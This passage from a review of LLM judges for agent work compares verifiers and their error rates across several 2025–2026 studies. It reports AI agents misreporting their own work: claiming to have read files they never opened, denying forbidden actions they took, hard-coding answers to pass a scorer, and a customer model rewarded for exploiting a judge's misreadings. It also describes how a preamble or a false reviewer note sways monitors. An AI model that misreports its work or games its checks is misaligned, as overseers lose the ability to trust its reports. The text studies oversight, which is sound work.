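Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two judges that other researchers had built for web benchmarks. WebVoyager's judge gives GPT-4o up to the last 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but no record of the agent's actions. WebJudge first uses o4-mini to list the key points of the task and rate the screenshots. It then bases its decision on the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions, leaving out the final answer because the agent may have invented it.

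The comparison uses CUAVerifierBench, a collection of 246 transcripts from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates websites. In-house experts labelled 140 of them. External annotators managed by Browserbase labelled the other 106, with at least two people per transcript. The table gives the judges' error rates on outcome. It includes a version of each older judge that runs on GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses.

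| Judge | Model | False acceptance, in-house | False alarms, in-house | False acceptance, Browserbase | False alarms, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

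The Universal Verifier passes far fewer failures than the others, but it rejects nearly a third of the successes. This trade-off is reasonable for training data, where rejecting a success loses one example but accepting a failure teaches the wrong behaviour. It is less suitable for measuring how good an agent is. WebVoyager's judge marks Fara-7B as successful on 75% of WebVoyager's tasks, while the Universal Verifier gives 38%. Given the two judges' error rates, the true success rate is probably between these figures.

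The 0.01 error rate is probably too favourable. The published rates imply that the in-house set contains 59 failures, so 0.01 means zero or one mistake in each run, and a judge that makes no mistakes on 59 cases could still have a true error rate of about 5%. Rosset's team also developed the judge on this set, over 32 experiments in three weeks, so the set isn't a fresh test.

On the Browserbase set, the judge's false acceptance rate was only 0.08, but many of its passes were still wrong because Fara-7B usually failed. The published rates imply 17 successes and 89 failures. The judge therefore passed about 12 successes and 7 failures, a precision of about 62%. In 2025, Lù and colleagues considered a higher precision, 70%, a severe limit on judges' usefulness.

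### What a stronger model changes

Replacing the model inside the older judges mostly made them stricter. On the in-house set, GPT-5.2 cut WebJudge's false acceptance rate from 0.22 to 0.07 but raised its false alarm rate from 0.33 to 0.57, and its kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33. This is probably because the new model still received the same evidence. WebJudge's input still left out the agent's final answer, and WebVoyager's judge still had no record of the actions. When the input lacks proof of success, a judge can't verify the outcome, and models may differ in whether they assume success or failure.

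The share of successes a judge passes minus the share of failures it passes measures the judge's skill separately from its strictness. A judge that guesses gets zero, however strict it is. With GPT-5.2, WebJudge's difference fell from 45 to 36 points on the in-house set and from 48 to 45 on the Browserbase set. The difference for WebVoyager's judge rose from 31 to 46 points on the in-house set and from 28 to 54 on the Browserbase set.

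Rosset and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that their judge's advantage comes from its design and not from the model. When they ran the Universal Verifier on GPT-4o, its false acceptance rate on the in-house set was 0.36 and its false alarm rate was 0.12, so it accepted correct claims 52 points more often than false ones. The gap for WebVoyager's judge was 31 points with the same model, so the design helps a great deal. But switching the Universal Verifier to GPT-5.2 raised its gap to 72 points in the same series of tests. The model contributed about as much as the design, and the near-zero false acceptance rate needed both.

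### A judge that flagged 77% of cases

Errors in the other direction can be just as large. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play an airline customer and lead a booking agent into breaking its rules. Programs checked 16 of the 20 rules. A language-model judge helped score the other four, which seemed to require understanding the conversation, such as whether the agent had suggested a return flight when one was plausible.

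Two annotators later labelled 208 cases under these four rules and disagreed on only one. In the other 207, they found 42 violations (20%), while the judge flagged 159 (77%). The judge missed only four of the 42 violations, but it also flagged 121 of the 165 cases in which the agent had followed the rule, a false alarm rate of 73%. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.08.

The judge did worst on the rule that the agent must get explicit confirmation before it changes anything, such as by booking or cancelling. Mishra and colleagues rate this rule as critical, but none of the judge's flags under it were correct. Over 90% of the agent's tool calls were searches, so there was usually nothing to confirm.

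Before the human check, the only evidence for the judge's quality was that repeated calls gave the same label more than 90% of the time. A judge can misread a rule the same way every time, so this test could not reveal such an error. During training with one of the three methods, flags under the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302 over successive versions of the customer model. A program that looks for changes made without prior confirmation found no violation among them. The customer model had become better at producing conversations that the judge misread, and it was rewarded for them.

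### Agreement that depends on the question

The same judge can match a human reviewer closely on one question and hardly at all on another. In *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), two judges read about 3,100 simulated conversations between customers and a bank's agent, along with the actions the agent had taken. The judges looked for messages that claimed an action the agent had not taken, denied one it had taken, or otherwise misrepresented the status of a request. Huyut coded 100 of the conversations without seeing the judges' labels.

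Kappa between Huyut and the two judges was 0.81 and 0.92 on denied actions, and 0.75 and 0.90 on claims of actions not taken. It was at most 0.09 on otherwise misleading messages, a category Huyut did not interpret.

For the two categories with high agreement, a reviewer only has to compare a message with a list of actions. In the third, the reviewer must decide what counts as misleading, and the bank's manual makes this harder. When a transfer matches a sanctions-style screening list, the manual requires the agent to tell the customer that the transfer is "under standard processing". The judges often labelled this sentence misleading. Agreement was still close to chance after Huyut excluded those labels.

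Results in the reliable categories showed a problem that Advani's study of false success did not test for. In 26% of the 287 conversations where the agent broke a rule, both judges found that it denied taking the forbidden action. Typically the agent processed a customer's withdrawal from a loan after the 14-day limit, then told the customer that the limit had passed and it could not process the withdrawal. Someone who read only the messages would record a correct refusal. Huyut treats the 26% as approximate, partly because the customer's scripted second message is written as if the agent had refused, which may invite the denial.

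### The 77–82% ceiling in AgentJudgeBench

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six of its judges, regardless of size, reached only 77 to 82% agreement with a reference program on hard requests, which are vaguely worded versions of easy ones. In each test, a model reads a request and writes a list of tool calls, which nobody executes. The program compares the list with a correct one and scores the choice of tools, their arguments, their order and how much of the request they cover. The judge gives each of these 0, 0.5 or 1 without seeing the correct list. Agreement is one minus the difference between the two scores.

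The full results range from 69% to 85%, which is wider than the headline range, and depend mostly on which model wrote the tool calls. Comparing the judges with one that gives everything full marks explains much of this variation. That judge's agreement with the program would equal the program's average score.

| Model that wrote the tool calls | Agreement if a judge gives full marks to everything | Agreement of the six judges |
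|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |

For the two models at the top of the table, the judges did at most 1.7 points better than a judge that approves everything. The prompt encouraged approval by telling judges to start from full marks. When Verma and colleagues changed the starting score to 0.5, average agreement rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B but by no more than one point for the Llama 70B, Qwen and GPT-5.4 models. The judges simply found few of the faults in plausible lists of tool calls.

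Verma and colleagues also had people review 120 hard cases, one reviewer per case. When the judges saw the correct list, their agreement on these cases was 78 to 83% with the program and 68 to 79% with the reviewers. The reviewers were more lenient than the program. For example, they accepted extra arguments that the tool allowed but the reference list did not contain, while the program took off half a mark. QwQ-32B agreed best with the program but ranked fourth when people set the reference.

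### How good the human reference is

How much human reviewers disagree about agents' work depends on who they are and what they have to decide. In *AgentRewardBench*, a second expert agreed with the first on 89.3% of a sample of transcripts, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.78. The two annotators on each Browserbase transcript agreed on 79.6% of outcomes, with a kappa of 0.57. In *PROBE*, kappa was 0.985, but both annotators were co-authors of the paper and shared an understanding of its rules that outside reviewers would not have had.

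Agreement also depends on what reviewers see. Huyut had to correct nine codes because the first coding sheet left out an identity check that the bank's system had already run. The first version of the judges' prompt left out the same check, so a human and a judge could agree and both be wrong.

Even expert labels are open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 transcripts that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had marked as successes, and considered eight failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one showing a phone screen. One reviewer made all eight judgments under stricter guidelines, so they don't prove that 27% of the success labels are wrong. But if many of the labels are wrong, the 2025 judges' precision was even lower than 70%.

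The Browserbase annotators first judged each transcript without seeing the Universal Verifier's result, then read its verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. In this second stage they changed 34 outcome judgments (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. The error rates in the table of judges above use the second-stage labels. The rates that Rosset and colleagues publish for one run of their judge are enough to reconstruct the counts for both stages.

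| Reviewers' label | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the verdict: success | 11 | 18 |
| Before reading the verdict: failure | 4 | 73 |
| After reading the verdict: success | 11 | 6 |
| After reading the verdict: failure | 4 | 85 |

The judge's verdicts are the same in both halves of the table, but the number of successes the reviewers count drops from 29 to 17. The judge's false alarm rate also drops, from 0.62 to 0.35, and kappa rises from 0.39 to 0.63. The false acceptance rate barely changes, from 0.05 to 0.04.

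One reading is that the judge found real failures that people had missed. An annotator described several, including a search for a Porsche in which the agent had set the right filters but a cheaper car was still visible in the results. In another task, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps and never gave it to the user. Anyone can confirm such mistakes from the transcript. The annotators still disagreed with the judge on ten transcripts after reading its reasoning, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

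The judge may instead have swayed the annotators. They knew they were looking at its verdict, and only one of their 34 changes went against it. Rosset and colleagues didn't include a control, such as a plausible but wrong critique, so nobody knows how many labels the annotators would have changed on bad advice. Some changes may also reflect a new standard rather than a discovered mistake. For example, one annotator accepted an agent's list of services at UPS locations because they sounded normal, then rejected it because no screenshot showed them, though the list may well have been correct.

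I'd expect both to have happened, but the choice matters for what the study can claim.

Rosset and colleagues write that their judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, comparing its kappa of 0.58 with the annotators' 0.53 to 0.57. The 0.58 is based on labels the annotators gave after reading the judge's verdict. Against the labels they gave independently, the judge's kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators at that stage.

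The evidence for the Universal Verifier's low false acceptance rate is stronger. WebVoyager's original judge passed about 53 of the 89 transcripts that reviewers finally labelled failures. Even if all 12 relabelled transcripts were among those 53 and were really successes, it would still have passed about 41 of the remaining 77 failures, or 53%. The same calculation gives about 31% for the original WebJudge, compared with 5% for the Universal Verifier.

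Overall agreement is less certain because Rosset and colleagues give results on the independent labels only for their own judge, the Universal Verifier, whose kappa is 0.39. On the same labels, WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 would have a kappa of about 0.66 if it passed all 12 relabelled transcripts and about 0.14 if it passed none. New reviewers could settle the matter by examining the 12 transcripts without seeing any judge's verdict.

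## Experiments on what the judge is shown and told

Some checks take more effort than reading a transcript but far less than repeating the agent's work. A judge can query the database that the agent changed, rerun one calculation from a long experiment, or start from a fact that a program has already computed. Researchers test whether these checks provide most of the benefit of a more demanding one by keeping the agent's work fixed and changing what the judge sees.

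### Judges that can inspect the environment

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 agent runs on 155 tasks, which cover web research, work on files and databases, and editing in PowerPoint, Word and Excel. For everything except web research, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded actions to restore the environment as the agent had left it. A judge then had either the transcript alone or the transcript and tools to open the files, query the database, look at the screen or search the web.

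The table gives each judge's F1 score out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of successes that the judge passes.

| Task | GPT-5-mini, transcript only | GPT-5-mini, with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, transcript only | DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
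| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised both averages by about 13 points, roughly a third of the gap to a perfect score. The average gives each row equal weight, so the office tasks account for about three quarters of GPT-5-mini's gain, although they make up only a fifth of the runs. Tools probably help most on office tasks because it is hard to tell from a list of clicks and keystrokes how a slide turned out.

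Tools helped least on the database tasks, which are the closest to the refund example. About half of the database runs are successes, so a judge that passed every run would score about 67, the same as GPT-5-mini scored with tools. A strict but fairly accurate judge can also score 67, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5-mini was guessing. Even a judge that can query a database may not run the query it needs, or may misread the result.

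Shi and colleagues write that their judges with tools consistently beat the best transcript judges, but only DeepSeek-V3.2 did. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from transcripts alone, ahead of GPT-5-mini with tools. For budget reasons, the main comparison gave tools only to the two models in the table, so it doesn't show how much Gemini 3 Pro would gain from tools.

Allowing DeepSeek-V3.2 more rounds of tool use raised its scores on every kind of task tested, with the largest gains from the first added rounds. More reasoning helped less. GPT-5-mini's average rose from 72.4 at low reasoning effort to 76.0 at medium, then fell to 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better with its reasoning mode on.

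Inspection costs more because the judge makes more model calls and somebody has to provide an environment for it to inspect. In *AJ-Bench*, each office run needed its own cloud machine. In the comparison by Sanayei and colleagues, judges with tools cost three to five times as much as one that read only the final response.

### A judge that reads the final state

The agent writes part of the transcript, and even if its messages are removed, it chose the tool calls that remain. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) therefore tested a judge that never sees the transcript. The question was whether an agent had done harm, such as stealing card details or deleting documents, and not whether it had finished its task.

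One judge read the transcript, another had read-only tools for inspecting the final state, and a third had both. All three used the same model and the same definitions of harm. The table shows the share of confirmed harms each judge caught when run with a DeepSeek model on OS-Harm, a set of 150 computer-use runs that people had labelled.

| Environment | Confirmed harms | Transcript judge | State judge | Either of the two | One judge with both |
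|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and command line | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% | 69% |

In one browser task, the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy. The transcript recorded this as writing a card, and only the stored data showed that the user's own card was gone. But the browser figures overstate the state judge's performance, because they leave out runs on which either judge gave no verdict, and the state judge gave none on 26 of the 75 runs.

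The state judge missed ten harms that the transcript judge caught. In eight of them, the agent had followed a harmful instruction but left no change. The state judge also couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, because it had no earlier snapshot to compare. It would also be unable to verify a claim such as "I checked the balance before issuing the refund", since the check leaves no trace in the account.

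Reading the state also caused false alarms. On OS-Harm, the transcript judge flagged 6 of 86 harmless runs and the state judge flagged 14. Flagging a run whenever either judge flagged it caught six more harms than the transcript judge alone, but also raised nine more false alarms. People had labelled these runs from the transcripts, so some of the extra alarms may be real harms that the labellers couldn't see.

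Sending disagreements to a person could reduce errors. In the published counts, the two judges disagreed on 24 of the 147 OS-Harm runs that both had judged. If a reviewer settled all 24 correctly, 19 errors would remain, compared with 26 for the transcript judge alone. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable guide to where an expensive check is worthwhile, but it doesn't identify the 19 runs on which both judges were wrong.

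The combined judge, which had both kinds of evidence, made 12.6 tool calls per OS-Harm run, while the state judge made 24.1. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge stops investigating once it has an account of what happened, and they recommend keeping two separate judges. It's less clear that the drop in tool calls did any harm. They write that the combined judge missed more than the state judge, but their figures show this only in the browser, where the gap was one or two runs. In the other two environments, the combined judge caught slightly more. Some of the skipped calls would presumably have looked up facts already in the transcript.

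The combined judge also cost less per OS-Harm run than the state judge, at 2.1 cents against 3.6 with DeepSeek and 27 cents against 51 with GPT-4.1. Two separate judges cost even more, since the transcript judge needs its own call.

A smaller experiment by Setia and colleagues tested whether wording alone can mislead a transcript judge. They kept the agent's command and its effect identical and varied the surrounding text. When the task asked the agent to confirm its compliance, the transcript judge caught four of six harms. When the task also opened with a preamble that presented the work as authorised, the transcript judge caught one of six. The state judge caught all six both times. With so few runs, the difference in the transcript judge's results could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Asking the agent to write more about its own work made no clear difference. The experiment is therefore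 weak evidence that the authorisation preamble misled the judge, and no evidence that the agent's own account did.

### Rerunning only the suspicious calculations

A judge of research work can rerun part of an experiment. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight agent systems attempt 100 tasks based mostly on published scientific papers. A judge built on Claude Opus 5 then looked for 45 kinds of failure in the 800 resulting runs. It received each run's code, logs, data and report, and could execute code on a command line.

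The judge is instructed to check whether reported numbers have a plausible size and sensible units. It should rerun a calculation only if the number looks suspicious, reading can't settle the matter, and the rerun takes a few lines of code. The judge normally had 90 minutes per run, but Fei and colleagues extended this to three and a half hours for some tasks. Without the extension, a rerun sometimes used up the time before the judge had finished its report.

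Three experts labelled 50 of the runs. The judge's kappa with them was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for Claude Opus 5 reading only the transcript in a single call. The judge found 81% of the failures the experts had marked, and 85% of the failures it reported were among theirs. The corresponding figures for Opus were 64% and 70%. But the judge also had the files, a detailed rubric and up to 90 turns, so the comparison can't show how much the reruns contributed.

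Fei and colleagues list several errors that they say a judge can detect only by recalculating a number from the agent's own code and data. These include wrong units, optimisation that collapsed, test data that leaked into training, methods tuned to the scorer's feedback, and results that come from toy data. The cases they describe mostly needed less than a rerun:

- One agent reported a contact area between a protein and DNA of 47 square ångströms, where a specialist would expect more than 1,000. Knowing the usual size is enough to suspect a mistake in the units.
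- In a weather-forecasting run, the code divided by the number of latitudes (121) when it should have divided by the number of longitudes (240). This inflated the reported error from about 26.9 metres to 37.9, as anyone who reads the code can work out with a calculator.
- A report gave the energy use of a slimmed-down neural network as about 596 picojoules. The agent's results file gave 1,191.4, the same as for the full network.
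- A script for a quantum-computing task returned a stored answer unless someone switched on a setting that the scorer never used. The real search was in the file but didn't run.

They also write that many of their sharpest findings involved no rerun. So most of the benefit may come from opening the agent's files and comparing them with its report, which takes fewer resources than running anything.

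Recomputing both scores from saved predictions would not settle the claim of a three-point gain either. It would probably confirm the scores, but someone would still have to repeat the training with new random seeds.

This judge is also poorly suited to accepting claims, because it must find a quota of faults. Its instructions ask for 25 to 40 distinct issues per run, and a program normally rejects a report with fewer than 28. After a rejection, the next attempt must list at least five more. The quota is lower for thin or badly broken runs, but the judge has no way to report that a run was sound. That is acceptable for the catalogue of failures Fei and colleagues wanted, but not for deciding whether to believe an agent.

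### Letting a program establish the facts

A program can determine exactly which files an agent opened, so a judge doesn't have to. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) divided the work this way in OverclaimBench, a test presented in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, reviewed five collections of 100 to 519 files each, among them a billing service's code, 240 mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog.

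The program first finds the lines that appear in only one file of the collection. It counts a file as opened if any of that file's unique lines appeared in the agent's tool output. If the agent left any file unopened, a judge built on Claude Opus 4.8 receives the program's findings on each file, the agent's final message and any report the agent saved, but not the transcript. The judge decides whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or claimed to have read everything.

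Of 1,140 reviews, 774 (67.9%) were incomplete. The agent admitted this in 152 of them, said nothing about it in 213, and claimed full coverage in 409. Smyth and colleagues count the last two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, as misleading. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. These rates don't apply to agents' work in general, because the collections were deliberately demanding and simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

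In the most extreme example Smyth and colleagues publish, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. In another, Grok-4.6 opened 106 of the backlog's 519 files and claimed to have read every ticket and linked record. One of the records it never opened described a nightly backup that was logged as successful although its remote stage had been failing for weeks. The researchers had planted that defect and others to see what incomplete reviews would miss. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

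To validate the judge, Smyth and colleagues obtained eight verdicts on each of the 774 incomplete reviews. All eight agreed in 705 cases (91.1%). In most of the other 69, the verdicts were split between an omission and an explicit false claim, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. But this test measures only repeatability. The judge that Mishra and colleagues used on airline conversations was about as consistent, yet most of its flags were wrong.

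One reason to trust this judge more is that it only has to compare a statement with a known fact, and Huyut's judges agreed well with a human reviewer on such questions. The distinction between admitting a gap and omitting it is less certain. When Smyth and colleagues looked for examples to publish whose labels a reader would agree with on sight, they found no such admission in two of the five collections and no such omission in a third. But even if every omission were excusable, 52.8% of the incomplete reviews would still contain an explicit false claim.

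The program counts a file as opened if the agent read even one line, which also limits what the judge can find. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol opened all 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all, but it had read 57% of their lines. The program classed this review as complete, so the judge never considered the claim. A stricter program could count lines, but that still wouldn't show whether the agent had understood them.

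### Better evidence against a better judge

People with a fixed budget often have to choose between using a stronger model as the judge and giving their current one more evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared these options in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, using answers, summaries and other written text instead of agents' claims. They ran the same judge with and without the material that the text had to respect.

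In one case, an assistant retrieved three passages about building costs and told a user that the passages didn't give the price of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The clearest result comes from Kumar and colleagues, who tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The document made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini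 Flash. If a transcript lacks the deciding fact, it is probably not worth paying for a more expensive judge to read it.

The judge may need only a little of the source. When checking answers to questions, it found 91% of the errors when given the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, and 93% when given the full source. False alarms were slightly higher with the shorter source, at 3.73 per error-free answer compared with 3.36. Numbering the sentences of the full source and requiring the judge to give a citation for every error it reported reduced false alarms to 2.88. If the result for partial sources carries over to agents, a judge could check a refund using a few rows of the database, provided that something reliably finds the right rows.

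The recall figures are less certain than the balanced accuracies because a second model had to match each complaint to an error that people had marked. In a larger test on the same collection of answers, recall measured this way rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it. Under a stricter rule based on quoted words, recall was 95% without the source and 92% with it.

Some kinds of evidence made the judge worse. With a news article to check against, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences in summaries. When Kumar and colleagues added a correct summary written by a person, it wrongly flagged 70%, apparently because it treated anything missing from the human summary as an error. A reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer, and gave a higher balanced accuracy (0.92) than the source material did (0.85). The required final state of a refund is like that single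 right answer, but a reference transcript is more like the human summary, because an agent can reach the same state by several routes.

Giving the judge the wrong source also increased false alarms. The judge raised 20.9 per error-free answer when it had the source for a different answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source and 7.5 when it had the right one. A judge that looks up the wrong customer's account would have a similar problem.

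Poor evidence does more harm when the judge's comments go back to the model for revision. In a test of instruction following, the first drafts met 84% of the requirements that a program could check. Revising them using comments from a judge that saw only the draft lowered the share to 70%, while simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%.

### A false note from an earlier reviewer

A judge with the right evidence may still give the wrong verdict because of something it was told. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four judges that had tools and were instructed to investigate before deciding. The judges assessed database, file and search tasks from *AJ-Bench*, software repairs, and terminal tasks.

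Each judge first assessed a run three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then assessed the run three more times with only one change, an added one-sentence note that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and the tasks. Every judge lost some correct verdicts on every set of tasks. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

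In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. Without the note, the judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 rows were there and passed the run. With the note, it still confirmed the rows but failed the run.

Brown and colleagues sort the harmful changes into three types. In over-trust, the judge investigates and states the right conclusion but then defers to the note, as in the database example. In hallucination, it invents evidence that supports the note. In under-investigation, it stops at the first sign that the note might be right. Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful changes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus, while the errors of the two open-weight judges were spread across all three types. These shares depend on the judgment of another language model, which sorted the changes by comparing each judge's runs with and without the note.

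The types need different remedies. Requiring a minimum number of checks should reduce under-investigation, and a separate step that fetches every piece of cited evidence, like the one Sanayei and colleagues built, should catch inventions. Neither would reduce over-trust much, because in those cases the judge already has the right evidence and has read it correctly.

For the two Claude judges, verdicts changed more often when the judge had taken more turns. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that investigation offers no protection. But difficult cases may both need more turns and be easier to overturn, which would also explain the pattern. The correlations were weak (about 0.2), and they were negative for the open-weight judges.

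The note's wording mattered a great deal. In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6, stating that there was a fault had a much larger effect than asking the judge to look for that fault. Confident wording had more effect than cautious wording, and an expert's opinion had more effect than an earlier model judge's. Naming a reviewer without giving an opinion had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

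These results matter when a cheap judge screens every claim and a more expensive one examines those it flags, which is a common way to save money. The judge in the earlier example flags 150 of 1,000 claims, 90 of them wrongly. Suppose the more expensive judge would clear all 90 if it didn't see the first judge's label. If seeing the label overturns 40% of those correct verdicts, 36 true claims stay flagged. If it overturns 10%, nine do. The 40% is a worst case for a note from a supposed expert, and a label from another model should have less influence. But a flag is an allegation of failure, and notes alleging failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes alleging success on four of the five sets of tasks.

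Showing the cheap judge's label to the more expensive judge also makes the latter a less reliable check on the former. The two will agree more often than if they had judged the evidence separately, so the cheap judge's error rate will look too low. The same influence may affect human reviewers, which could be one reason the Browserbase annotators changed labels after reading the Universal Verifier's verdicts.

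Brown and colleagues found that simple countermeasures reduced but did not eliminate the harmful changes, and also prevented some notes from correcting mistakes. A system designer can avoid this trade-off by hiding the label until the second judge has recorded its verdict, then combining the two verdicts with weights based on how often each judge is right.

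## Statistics on mistakes that judges and agents share

Two judges can make the same mistake even if neither sees the other's verdict. A judge may also miss the same mistakes that the agent overlooked in its own work, and so catch little that the agent didn't. And it may favour output from its own model family, which distorts comparisons between agents. Each of these problems needs its own measurements, although people often treat them as one.

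Most of the measurements come from multiple-choice questions or from comparisons of two pieces of text, and only a few come from agent transcripts.

### What remains after an agent checks its own work

In an invented example, an agent produces 100 wrong results, of which a judge would catch 60. The agent runs on the same model as the judge and checks its work before reporting. It fixes 50 of the 60 mistakes that the judge would have caught and none of the other 40. The judge catches 10 of the 50 wrong results that remain, so its sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 20%, although the judge itself has not changed.

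The fall depends on which mistakes the agent fixes. If it had fixed 50 of the 100 at random, it would have removed about 30 that the judge would catch and 20 that it would miss. The judge would then catch 30 of the remaining 50, which is still 60%. In general, suppose the agent fixes a share f of the mistakes the judge would catch and a share g of the others. A judge whose sensitivity was s now has a sensitivity of

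s(1 − f) / [s(1 − f) + (1 − s)(1 − g)].

In the example, s is 0.6, f is 5/6 and g is 0. Sensitivity falls whenever f is larger than g.

The agent's check is still worth having because it halves the number of wrong results the agent reports. But 40 mistakes get past the judge with or without this check, because it removes only mistakes the judge would have caught. If the agent had instead fixed 50 mistakes at random, only 20 would have got past the judge. The two checks therefore catch more mistakes together when they fail on different cases.

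In the closest experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in separate fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Of the errors found by at least one review in a pair, both reviews found 52% when they were by the same model and 37 to 46% when they were by different models, a modest difference.

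Because the errors were planted, they had not survived a check by the model that wrote the work, so the experiment could not detect the fall in sensitivity described above. Song also could not confirm that the records of Claude's reviews were unedited. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would collect the false claims an agent still makes after checking its own work and compare how many of them a judge on the same model and a judge on a different model catch.

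### How alike models' mistakes are

Without that test, the best evidence is indirect. If models in general fail on the same questions, a judge will probably miss much of what an agent misses, even when the two run on different models.

Error consistency measures how often two models are right or wrong on the same questions, with the same correction for chance as Cohen's kappa. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). If they are actually both right or both wrong on 90% of them, their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

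Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this into a measure called CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

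Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the graded models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. This pattern would appear if judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves, but the correlation alone doesn't prove that this is the cause.

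*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Pairs from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

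Even unrelated models will often choose the same wrong option if it is more tempting than the others, which weakens this measure. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each option is. The 60% figure also can't be applied to judges that only pass or flag a claim. Each claim has only one wrong verdict, so two judges that are both wrong always agree. For such judges, the useful measure is how often they are wrong on the same claims.

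Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. Five small open-weight models were right on 66% of pairs on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.20. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92%, with a correlation of 0.56. These three shared errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The multiple is high partly because they rarely err. If each judge were wrong on 40% of pairs, the same correlation would give a multiple of only 1.8.

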